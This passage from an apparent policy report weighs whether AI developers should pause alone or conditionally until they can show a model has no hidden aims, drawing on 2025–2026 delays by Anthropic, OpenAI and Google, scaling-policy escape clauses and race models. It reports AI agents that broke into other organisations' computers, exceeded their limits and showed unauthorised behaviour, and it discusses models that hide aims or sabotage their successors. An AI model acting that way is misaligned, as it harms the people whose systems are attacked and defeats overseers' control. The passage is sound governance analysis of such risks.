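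Qian thinks Americans make similar mistakes about Chinese AI today, confusing ambitions with achievements, resources with useful capabilities, and single examples with the general picture. People point to prominent researchers who have returned to China, for instance, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. People also cite China's electricity generation, which is about twice that of the US, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack.

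Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has also criticised the story of a US–China race, arguing that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first. If he is right, American developers may be hurrying to beat a competitor with a different goal. Their hurry could also create the race they fear, since Chinese leaders can read American announcements about winning.

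A developer's financial stake tempts it to think badly of its rivals as well as to think well of its own leadership. Believing that rivals are careless helps it justify rules that would bind them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slower pace in September.

There is some evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for safety. The Hindustan Times reports that the company's defences against distillation might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of revenue, although they also protect its products from imitators. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

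Tech Trenches is sceptical of Anthropic's latest delay because outsiders never saw the original date for pre-training and won't see the actual one, so they have to trust the company about both. The blog accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic's share prospectus also disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so it isn't clear how much of the rise was due to the delay.

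Evidence about rivals is more trustworthy when it comes from people without a financial interest. Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI provide such evidence by measuring the length of the lead, although CAISI belongs to a government that wants to win the race. Nobody has made comparable measurements of how well rival developers would check a model for hidden aims. A developer that sets its threshold late because it believes its rivals are careless is therefore relying on the belief it can test least and has the strongest motive to hold.

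The table assumes that one developer is setting a threshold for itself and that the other beliefs stay the same.

| Belief about rivals | Placement it favours | Reason | Support for the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are a year or more behind | Early | The lead covers delays at several levels | Plausible for Chinese developers if they had little to copy |
| They are a few months behind | Late, if partial assurance is useful | An early threshold may use up the lead before the greatest danger | Strong for the leading American companies |
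| They are much less careful | Late, if leading reduces their risk | Losing the lead exposes everyone to a more dangerous system | Good on misuse for some Chinese developers, weak on alignment |
| They are about as careful | Early | Losing the lead adds little danger | Plausible among the leading American companies |
| They slow down when they have less to copy | Early | Waiting uses up less of the lead | Good for Chinese developers if all the American labs hold back |
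| They will wait only when danger is plain | Late | Rivals are more likely to join a later pause | Some, mainly from statements by governments and company leaders |
| A rival state's lead would be nearly as bad as catastrophe | Late, unless the lead would grow back | Even a small chance of losing the lead outweighs the benefit of waiting | Disputed |
| A rival state's lead would be much less bad than catastrophe | Early | Avoiding catastrophe justifies a larger chance of losing the lead | Disputed |

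## Whether one developer's threshold changes what others do

A developer has to guess how careful its rivals are, but it may also be able to make them more careful. Amodei calls his company's version of this idea the "Race to the Top". He means showing that a responsible practice is possible, then letting competition for staff, customers and good press push other companies to copy it. He doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. If an early threshold works this way, a developer that waits alone gains influence over its rivals as well as a safer system, which makes it harder to claim that its gains can't outweigh the loss of its lead. Almost all the evidence concerns safety practices in general, and only part of it carries over to alignment assurance.

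### How an example could spread

A developer that meets its own threshold for worst-case assurance proves that such assurance is possible, which rivals and governments can deny as long as nobody has produced it. The developer also shows roughly how long the work takes. If it publishes its methods, rivals can copy them for much less than they cost to develop.

What rivals learn depends on how the developer meets the threshold. At low capability levels, it can do so by showing that its agent is too weak to do harm. This teaches rivals little, because any rival with an equally weak agent can already make the same claim. At higher levels, rivals would learn much more, but the developer might fail. If it paused development for a year and still couldn't meet the threshold, its rivals would have a good reason never to adopt one like it. An early threshold is therefore most useful for demonstrating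 measures that engineers already know how to implement, such as access restrictions and monitoring.

Regulation can also spread one developer's practice to its rivals. In Karnofsky's experience of policy discussions, governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does, because officials care a great deal about whether a practice would slow the industry. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within eight months. Karnofsky observes that much of the most promising AI regulation that has passed or come close to passing now consists of requiring such a policy. But companies and lawmakers copied the practice of having a policy without the part that could make a company stop, and he doesn't think any government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections, or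 a pause under stated conditions.

The practice of admitting outside evaluators also spread within weeks. In September 2026 Anthropic committed, without waiting for others, to give such evaluators access like that of its employees. OpenAI agreed to do the same, and Amodei notes that the White House's accord with the leading American companies, signed later that month, advocated similar steps. This is good evidence that one developer's example can matter. But a company that admits embedded evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time, whereas one that delays for a long time could lose its lead.

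Amodei's own evidence comes from recruitment. Anthropic has hired thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts an offer, he says to them, "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He sees a similar effect, less often, with customers and the media.

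He gives no examples of X, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates, who have to fit Anthropic's culture, may cite X because they think it will please the company. Rivals could then overestimate how much X matters to recruits. Recruits' preferences could also discourage caution, because some researchers join a company to work on the most capable systems. Karnofsky expects that a lone pause would probably help rivals recruit and raise money.

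Customers benefit directly from some alignment assurance, such as assurance that a coding agent won't sabotage their software. They have much less reason to pay for assurance against a catastrophe that would harm everyone, because they would face the same danger whichever company they bought from.

### What a delay tells other people about the developer

Any company can claim to take safety seriously. Its claim is more believable if it does something that an insincere company would find too expensive. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies this idea of a costly signal to AI. The report distinguishes four ways in which a signal can be costly:

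- a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, which ties the sender's hands;
- a cost that the sender pays at the start and can't recover;
- a cost that the sender will keep paying in future, such as continuing inspections;
- a cost that the sender pays at the start but can reduce later by its own actions.

An announced threshold belongs to the first kind. A delay adds a cost of the second kind, because the company can't get the lost weeks back. The company may recover some of the expense later if customers come to prefer systems with stronger assurance.

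How much observers learn about a developer's motives from a delay depends on how much lead the developer loses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the publicity from a delay is worth four weeks of lead to any developer, and that a developer truly worried about misalignment values the extra safety at another six weeks. If the delay loses three weeks of lead, even an unworried developer would choose it, so observers learn nothing about the developer's motives. If it loses seven weeks, only a worried developer would choose it. If it loses more than ten, neither would.

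An early threshold is a weak signal at first because it is easy to meet. A developer that can show its agent is incapable of serious harm gives up almost nothing by promising to show it. The signal becomes stronger when the threshold requires the developer to stop, which may be years later.

Even a strong signal shows only that the developer believes there is a danger. To be persuaded, observers must also think the developer is well placed to know. A rival whose own researchers have tested for the danger and found no sign of it may conclude that the developer is sincere but wrong.

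### What a public target does inside a company

A developer can set a good example only if its threshold leads its own staff to do the work needed to meet it. The most detailed evidence that this can happen is Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. He says researchers gave priority to building classifiers, separate systems that screen conversations for dangerous content, largely because they were under pressure from company policy to make its models robust to jailbreaks.

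After Anthropic built the classifiers, other teams had to fit them into its products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. Partner companies that sold Anthropic's models had to run the classifiers too. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous, so an official responsible for the policy followed the decisions across departments. Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed it had met its standard. After that, staff considering a change would point out that they would have to justify it in the next update.

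Karnofsky is unsure whether these defences deserved so much effort, but he is confident that Anthropic wouldn't have built them to this level without something like the policy. The policy had a more mixed effect on security. It drew staff towards a few prominent measures, especially limits on how much data could leave the company's systems, and he worries that they neglected ordinary security as a result. The later targets seemed out of reach and did not create the same urgency. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he is trying to beat his own record than when he is trying to beat the world record.

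Karnofsky also thinks the pressure came mostly from everyone knowing that the company's leaders had publicly backed the goal, and less from the threat of having to stop training. If he is right, a developer could get much of this benefit by publishing a target and a date, without promising to wait until it meets the target. Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion, since he led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy along those lines. But the jailbreak case fits his view, because the work got done without a long pause.

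### When a pause looks like a false alarm

Karnofsky's main objection to waiting alone is that a developer in the grey zone, with no compelling evidence of danger, would seem to be raising a false alarm. He thought that in the political conditions of early 2026, a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its rivals.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system is seriously dangerous. It believes the developer would pause 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real, and 30 per cent of the time if it were not, out of nervousness or a wish for attention. If the developer pauses, the government should raise its estimate of the danger to about 23 per cent. Each pause that seems unnecessary gives the government reason to think the developer pauses more often without a real danger, which makes the next pause less persuasive. If the government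 came to believe this happened 60 per cent of the time instead of 30, a pause would raise its estimate from 10 per cent to only about 13 per cent.

Something like this happened in 2019, when OpenAI described its GPT-2 language model as too dangerous to release in full. OpenAI released the whole model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have cited the episode ever since. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, and Tech Trenches treats Anthropic's latest warnings as the continuation of a series that began with the 2019 announcement.

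Announcing the threshold in advance can partly answer this objection. A developer that stops under a published rule can say that it lacks the required evidence, without claiming to have found a dangerous system. This works only if others accept the rule, and Karnofsky admits that he once overestimated how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe.

Political conditions have also changed since he wrote. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures between July and September 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organisations' computers. Rodriguez cites a finding that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. A developer that stopped now would have a more sympathetic audience. But in these incidents, agents exceeded their limits, often in badly configured tests.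 A developer worried about a system that hides its aims would still have little evidence to show the public.

Karnofsky also argues that the leading developer is the most credible one to propose that all developers stop, because nobody can accuse it of asking others to stop so that it can catch up. This supports waiting while ahead, but only if the pause is short enough to keep the lead, because the developer's calls for restraint will carry less weight if it falls behind.

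### What happened when developers held back

The earliest case is Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its first chatbot. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up AI progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

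*Decoding Intentions* treats this delay as a costly signal of restraint. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, though nobody knows how well Claude would have done. Its rivals did not show similar restraint, and ChatGPT's success set off a rush to release competing products. But the rivals could hardly have responded to the signal, because Anthropic explained it publicly only after the rush had begun.

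A pause in early 2025 did come from a threshold set in advance. Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, citing Bloomberg, reports that days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety team warned that the model might give dangerously detailed help with biological weapons. Amodei told his staff to take the time they needed to assess it. Under the company's policy at the time, a model that crossed a stated level of risk needed stronger safeguards. The model turned out to be less risky than feared, so the threshold delayed Anthropic only for as long as the assessment took.

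Anthropic held back Mythos for much longer, from February to June 2026, because of its skill at finding software flaws. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first model that the company publicly considered too risky for general release. By Amodei's account, Anthropic probably lost much of its lead because of the delay. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Tech Trenches.

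By June, the advantage that Anthropic had declined to sell may have been disappearing anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that after the US government flagged Anthropic's newly released models as dangerous, the company replied that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic was defending itself, so it had reason to play down its models' abilities. If it was right, it had held Mythos back for roughly as long as the model's abilities were unusual.

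In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that in August it had paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models for two weeks, and had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It paused because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and because it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyberattack capability in its safety framework. OpenAI had defined that level in advance, so the pause was partly a response to a threshold. But the threshold concerned cyberattacks rather than alignment, and OpenAI released Astra in September even though the safety tests were inconclusive.

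Anthropic did not match this pause, although it suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning after incidents of its own. That month it reported having a stronger model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) thought Anthropic would most likely be the first to build artificial general intelligence if every other leading company slowed down and Anthropic didn't pause internally. A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it for research, so it may give up revenue while extending its lead.

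OpenAI stopped again in late September. The Associated Press reported that it had paused training of its latest models after further incidents and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. This is the case closest to alignment, but OpenAI was reacting to bad behaviour it had already seen, whereas a worst-case threshold would have applied even if the model had behaved well. Google announced its new flagship model two days after OpenAI halted the release.

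### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training its next model comes closest to a threshold for alignment assurance. In a statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, so it moved the start from November to January. He says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay.

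Anthropic therefore chose to wait before it had seen anything go wrong, which is what an early threshold requires. But it did not publish the standard in advance, and it has not said what evidence would be enough. It may have raised its standard when the next training run was due. Rivals can't copy a threshold they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has met it.

Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its S-1, the prospectus that American companies file before selling shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the filing of 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month to strengthen protection against the theft of the model's parameters and other intellectual property. That length is compatible with six weeks, but the reported explanation does not mention alignment, which the November essay gives as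 a main reason. Anthropic may have added that aim later, or its lawyers may have mentioned only the reason that mattered most to investors. Either way, it would be a mistake to count all six weeks as time spent on alignment assurance.

Anthropic, which had delayed a training run, also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will not slow the frontier alone. He adds that the company's plan depends on AI systems that improve their successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not build them.

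Google did not slow its releases that autumn. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the company's new flagship model on 30 September. Google first gave the model to selected security experts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced that developers, businesses and the public could use it. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, bringing the total to four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

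Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol'a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* reports that, by Google's figures, Neon scored 61 on a widely used index of model capability, against 59 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Neon came third overall, behind larger and slower models. Google had therefore overtaken a model that Anthropic released in September, but these scores don't measure any loss from the delay. A model whose pre-training starts in January instead of November will reach customers later in 2027 than it otherwise would have, and any loss will appear only then. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models on 9 November.

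| Case | What prompted it | Length | Threshold set in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Reluctance to speed up AI progress | About a year from training to release | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Possible help with biological weapons | Unknown | Yes, for misuse |
| Mythos, 2026 | Skill at finding software flaws | February to June | No |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | An incident and a possible critical level of cyberattack capability | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Partly, for cyberattacks |
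| OpenAI, September 2026 | Further incidents and unauthorised behaviour | Unknown | No |
| Anthropic's next model, announced November 2026 | A decision to raise its own standard | At least six weeks | Not publicly |

Karnofsky predicted in February that a policy like Anthropic's would not cause any leading company to slow development significantly on its own. Nothing since has clearly contradicted him. The two thresholds that companies had written down in advance dealt with misuse and cyberattacks, and neither caused a long delay.

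### Whether anyone lost the frontier, and whether anyone followed

None of these developers clearly lost its place at the frontier by holding back. Anthropic let OpenAI launch first in 2022 and still became one of the leading companies. OpenAI released Astra soon after its August pause. Anthropic had not matched that pause, yet Mowshowitz judges that it had a difficult third quarter compared with OpenAI. By late October he thought Anthropic had the best model again. The lead changed several times in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with who had waited.

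This is evidence against the strongest form of the fear, that any developer that waits will immediately and permanently fall behind. It is weaker than it looks, because several companies slowed down at about the same time. One commenter on the six-week delay estimates that safety problems delayed OpenAI that autumn by about as much time as Anthropic gave up. If so, the two companies' relative positions did not change, and neither learned what would happen if it waited while the other continued.

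Rivals did adopt one of Anthropic's practices, restricting who could use a new model's capabilities. After Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could repair their software, OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyberattack abilities to a small group, and Google gave Argon to security experts before anyone else. They may have been following Anthropic's example, but they also faced similar risks and pressure from the same government, and Google was taking part in a voluntary American scheme for access to models before release. Google also ended its restriction sooner, making Argon generally available after 13 days, whereas Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for about four months.

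There is no comparable evidence so far that anyone has copied a delay in development. Tech Trenches points out that when OpenAI's leaders called for limits on superintelligence in November, they proposed no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

The practices that have spread so far are those that let a company keep developing its systems. This suggests that one developer could persuade others to adopt monitoring, sabotage tests and outside evaluators for alignment assurance. There is much less reason to expect them to adopt a rule requiring them to stop when those measures fall short.

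### Whether outsiders could check

A delay in training is harder for outsiders to verify than a delay in release, because very few people can see when a company starts to train a model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic might have just finished pre-training other models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would have been a normal gap in the schedule. Others reply that an employee would probably expose such a deception, and that Anthropic would be losing trust for a small gain. These are reasons to believe the company, but a rival deciding whether to risk its own lead would want better evidence.

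The prospectus supports the claim that the company delayed something for more than a month, but not the claim that it spent that time on alignment work. If Anthropic misdescribed an unpublished internal standard, that would be hard to prove.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones has the same weakness. Safety work is exempt from the wait. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work and has not promised to publish a record of how it uses the model.

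Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap. If they can see the training schedule and records of computer use, they can confirm when a run began and what the developer was waiting for. They would have to report this publicly, or at least to rivals and governments. Otherwise the delay may make the developer's system safer but will have little effect on anyone else.

### Why a year would be different

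Once a developer can no longer credibly argue that its AI is incapable of causing a catastrophe, it might have to wait a year or more for worst-case assurance. None of these cases involved a year without development. Anthropic kept the first Claude from the public for about a year but continued its research, and the pauses in training either lasted weeks or have no known end date.

Competitors' gains during a delay may also grow faster than the length of the delay. Rodriguez points out that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead, but if a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, it might make several months' progress in that time. Suppose a rival's pace doubles every six months. Measured at today's pace, it would make about 1.6 months of progress during a six-week delay and about 26 months during a year's delay, or about sixteen times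 as much progress in roughly eight times as long. If its pace stayed constant, it would make 1.5 and 12 months of progress.

Some expenses continue during a pause. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. But Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and could keep selling its existing models, so a six-week pause would not strain its finances. A year-long pause might, if customers moved to better products while the company was still paying for computers meant for training.

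Google's recent history suggests that a company can recover from a long gap between flagship releases. The Free Press Journal reports that Google released no new flagship model between November 2025 and the announcement of Argon ten months later, while OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead. Within two months of that announcement, Google was competing near the top again. But it had kept developing models throughout, and it is one of the world's richest companies. A smaller developer that stopped its research for ten months would have a much harder time catching up.

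A company that gave up its lead for a year would also send a far more convincing signal than one that delayed for six weeks, and might persuade a government to act. But rivals might equally conclude that the company had made a foolish mistake. The cases of short delays provide almost no evidence about which is more likely.

These cases are also a biased sample, because developers mostly chose when to hold back. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public when it believed it was several months ahead, and it postponed its next training run when it had plenty of cash and two new models almost ready to sell. A company that keeps a threshold whatever its rivals do gives up that choice, and may have to stop when it is short of money, when its lead is only a few weeks, or when a rival is about to release something better.

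## Thresholds that depend on what rivals do

A conditional threshold falls between a unilateral threshold and no threshold at all, because the developer may go ahead if the stated facts about its rivals change. Several companies have published conditional thresholds for catastrophic risks in general. One for alignment would require worst-case assurance from some capability level onwards, but only while the condition about rivals was met.

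### METR's escape clause

When METR introduced responsible scaling policies in 2023, it suggested that companies include an escape clause that lets a developer set a safety commitment aside if rivals do not keep a similar one. Before using the clause, the developer would have to believe that its rivals' continued progress posed unacceptably high risks, and it would have to have exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. If it used the clause, it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep testing its models and working with governments on limits that would bind every developer.

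These duties would discourage developers from using the clause lightly, because using it would be embarrassing. But they fit alignment assurance badly. Under METR's wording, the company must declare an immediate danger of catastrophe. A developer in the grey zone can't honestly do that, because it knows only that it has failed to show its system is safe.

Karnofsky later suggested a much simpler clause, letting a developer drop its commitments if a company that did not share them was close to building more capable models. By 2026 he thought METR's language about unacceptable and immediate risk had been too strong. It was based on the assumption that capability tests would reveal the danger clearly and that policymakers would respond.

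### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises first to confirm rigorously that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

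OpenAI's condition depends on what a rival has already released, whereas Karnofsky's simpler clause would apply as soon as the rival was close to having a more capable model. OpenAI therefore has to wait longer before it can use the exception, and outsiders can see the release that allows it. But a misaligned system can do harm inside a company before any release, for example by tampering with its successor, and OpenAI's condition doesn't address a rival that takes that risk in private.

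OpenAI could rarely relax its alignment safeguards under a strict reading of the requirement not to increase overall risk, because a second misaligned system adds a separate chance of catastrophe.

It is uncertain how long the clause will last. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company's reason was that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and stronger evidence of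 aligned behaviour during training. As of early December, however, the company does not appear to have published a new edition of the framework or announced any use of the clause.

In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is looser than OpenAI's because it doesn't require a dangerous release by a rival before Google DeepMind may do less.

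### How Anthropic reversed the default

Anthropic's policy has contained an escape clause from the beginning, and GovAI traces how it widened. The first version, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version, from 2024, allowed it to do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

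Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, begins with a lower standard, which the company will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The old policy began with a high standard that Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match it. The company kept the protections it already had but moved the more demanding future ones, such as security against theft by foreign governments, into a list of recommendations for the industry. It also dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low.

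Karnofsky had pushed for this change since February 2025. He argues that the old policy's single list of requirements was meant to describe what would make AI safe worldwide, provide a framework for assessing Anthropic's own models, and give the company's staff targets. The new policy separates these purposes into recommendations for the industry, regular risk reports, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that Anthropic can change.

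His reasons are partly about commitments in general. A company that makes a rigid promise about a fast-changing technology may later find that it promised the wrong thing. Its safety staff then spend their time meeting the letter of the policy when other work would reduce more risk, and colleagues come to resent safety rules in general. He would rather reduce risk as much as possible for a given commercial sacrifice.

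Another reason was the pressure he had felt to judge Anthropic's models to be below the next threshold. These judgements can be very close. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was so close to the threshold that a small change in method could have put it above. If a pause of several years depends on such a number, the people calculating it will find it hard to be impartial.

Some evidence suggests that removing the penalty helped. Anthropic reported in its November securities filing that it had met the research threshold. A finding like that might have forced the company to pause under the old policy, but did not under the new one. This fits Karnofsky's argument, though Anthropic also had a legal reason not to understate the matter to investors.

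Anthropic could have kept the old promise and used the escape clause when it needed to. Karnofsky objects that staff would have had to work towards two incompatible plans, only one of them achievable. He also thinks that using the clause probably would not have alarmed anyone, so other developers would have learned only that a company can drop its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient.

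The new goals may still push the company to act. In February Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways round its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It did so without any threat of a pause, but it had a technical plan that it already expected to work. Nobody has such a plan for showing that a model has no hidden aims.

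### When Anthropic would still wait

Anthropic's policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which contains the conditional thresholds. The appendix covers three situations, two of which can require a delay.

| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
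| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | Meet or exceed their overall level of risk reduction for its own highly capable models | Yes, until it does so |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

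Anthropic uses "highly capable" specifically for models that cross the automated research threshold, the more demanding of the policy's two levels for misalignment. The appendix never requires a delay at the lower level, where a system could plausibly sabotage its successors. In this report's terms, the appendix sets a late conditional threshold.

The appendix also leaves out the case that matters most to the argument about ceding the frontier, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic then isn't safely in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures, so neither commitment to delay applies. This avoids ceding the frontier to that rival, but it also lets Anthropic go ahead without worst-case assurance under the conditions that create a race.

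Those conditions appear to hold now, since Anthropic says it has met the research threshold, its American rivals are close behind, and OpenAI released Astra after inconclusive tests. The appendix probably required none of Anthropic's recent restraint. In addition to putting off the training of its next model, the company has delayed the full internal use of one model and recently paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times. The policy allows such decisions, and since version 3.1 took effect in April, Anthropic has explicitly said that it may consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. But rivals can't rely on this restraint, because it is voluntary.

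### Going ahead because rivals do

When Anthropic goes ahead because rivals would pose similar dangers anyway, a requirement to explain the decision replaces METR's escape duties. This applies if Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by the small marginal risk of its own systems. It must then compare itself with its competitors and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. It must also explain in its risk report how the comparison affected its assessment and what benefits it expects from keeping its models or making better ones.

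The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision. If it plays a smaller part, Anthropic must publish the extra analysis, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can still decide.

The policy doesn't define what counts as a major role, and the executives who write the argument are best placed to present its role as minor. The trust has one way to check this, which is to demand an external review of any report. Otherwise, external review is required only when a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that other researchers couldn't judge its conclusions.

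Unlike METR's clause, Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to show that it has exhausted the alternatives. Anthropic has to describe its lobbying, but a company that had done very little could comply by saying so. But METR's clause applied only to a dramatic announcement that might never be made, while Anthropic's risk reports appear every three to six months. Regular reports are probably more useful for alignment, because they can show the evidence weakening before anyone is willing to declare an emergency.

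### Two developers who wait for each other

Suppose two equally capable developers can each wait or race in any month. Each waits if the other waited the month before, and otherwise races. If both waited or both raced last month, they do the same this month and can continue that way indefinitely.

With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier, neither developer has a reason to change course alone. A developer that races while the other waits gets 3 that month instead of 4, and one that waits while the other races gets 1 instead of 2. The same two promises can therefore keep both developers waiting or both racing, depending on their first moves.

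A conditional threshold can also discourage a rival that would take advantage of a unilateral one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival gets 4 points each month by racing while the other developer waits, 3 when both wait and 2 when both race. If the developer waits unconditionally, the rival does best by racing forever. If the developer responds by racing too, the rival gains one point for each month before the response and loses one for each month after it, compared with waiting. When the response takes *L* months, the rival scores more by racing only if the contest lasts less than 2*L* months. A rival that can hide its work for half a year would therefore gain from breaking a joint wait if it expected the contest to end within a year.

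Mistakes are a further problem. Suppose that in each month when one developer waits, the other has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the first is secretly racing, and that neither ever mistakes racing for waiting. After one mistake, A and B take turns to race. After a second, both race every month, because neither sees the other wait again. On average, it takes about 30 months to reach that point, or about 15 if the chance of error is 10 per cent.

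Companies would respond less mechanically than the calculation assumes, since they could call each other or forgive a single lapse, but it still shows why the default matters. If A and B both began under Anthropic's second policy, they would wait until they had evidence against each other, whereas under its third they would start by going ahead. The third policy requires Anthropic to match careful competitors only once all of them can make strong safety arguments, so if every developer adopted that rule, each could go ahead until the others could make such arguments.

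A company could solve this by going first. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic obtained strong assurance against catastrophic misalignment, it would say so publicly and offer to show relevant parties any evidence it couldn't publish. Other developers with similar policies would then have one fewer reason to proceed without waiting. But this requires one developer to produce the assurance before any rival has promised to slow down, which is the difficulty a conditional threshold is supposed to avoid.

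### Who decides whether the condition holds

Each company decides for itself whether its condition is met. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its best judgement. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know what protections competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He therefore opposed a stronger rule that would make Anthropic pause unless it had positive evidence about its rivals. He expects the appendix as written to do little good or harm.

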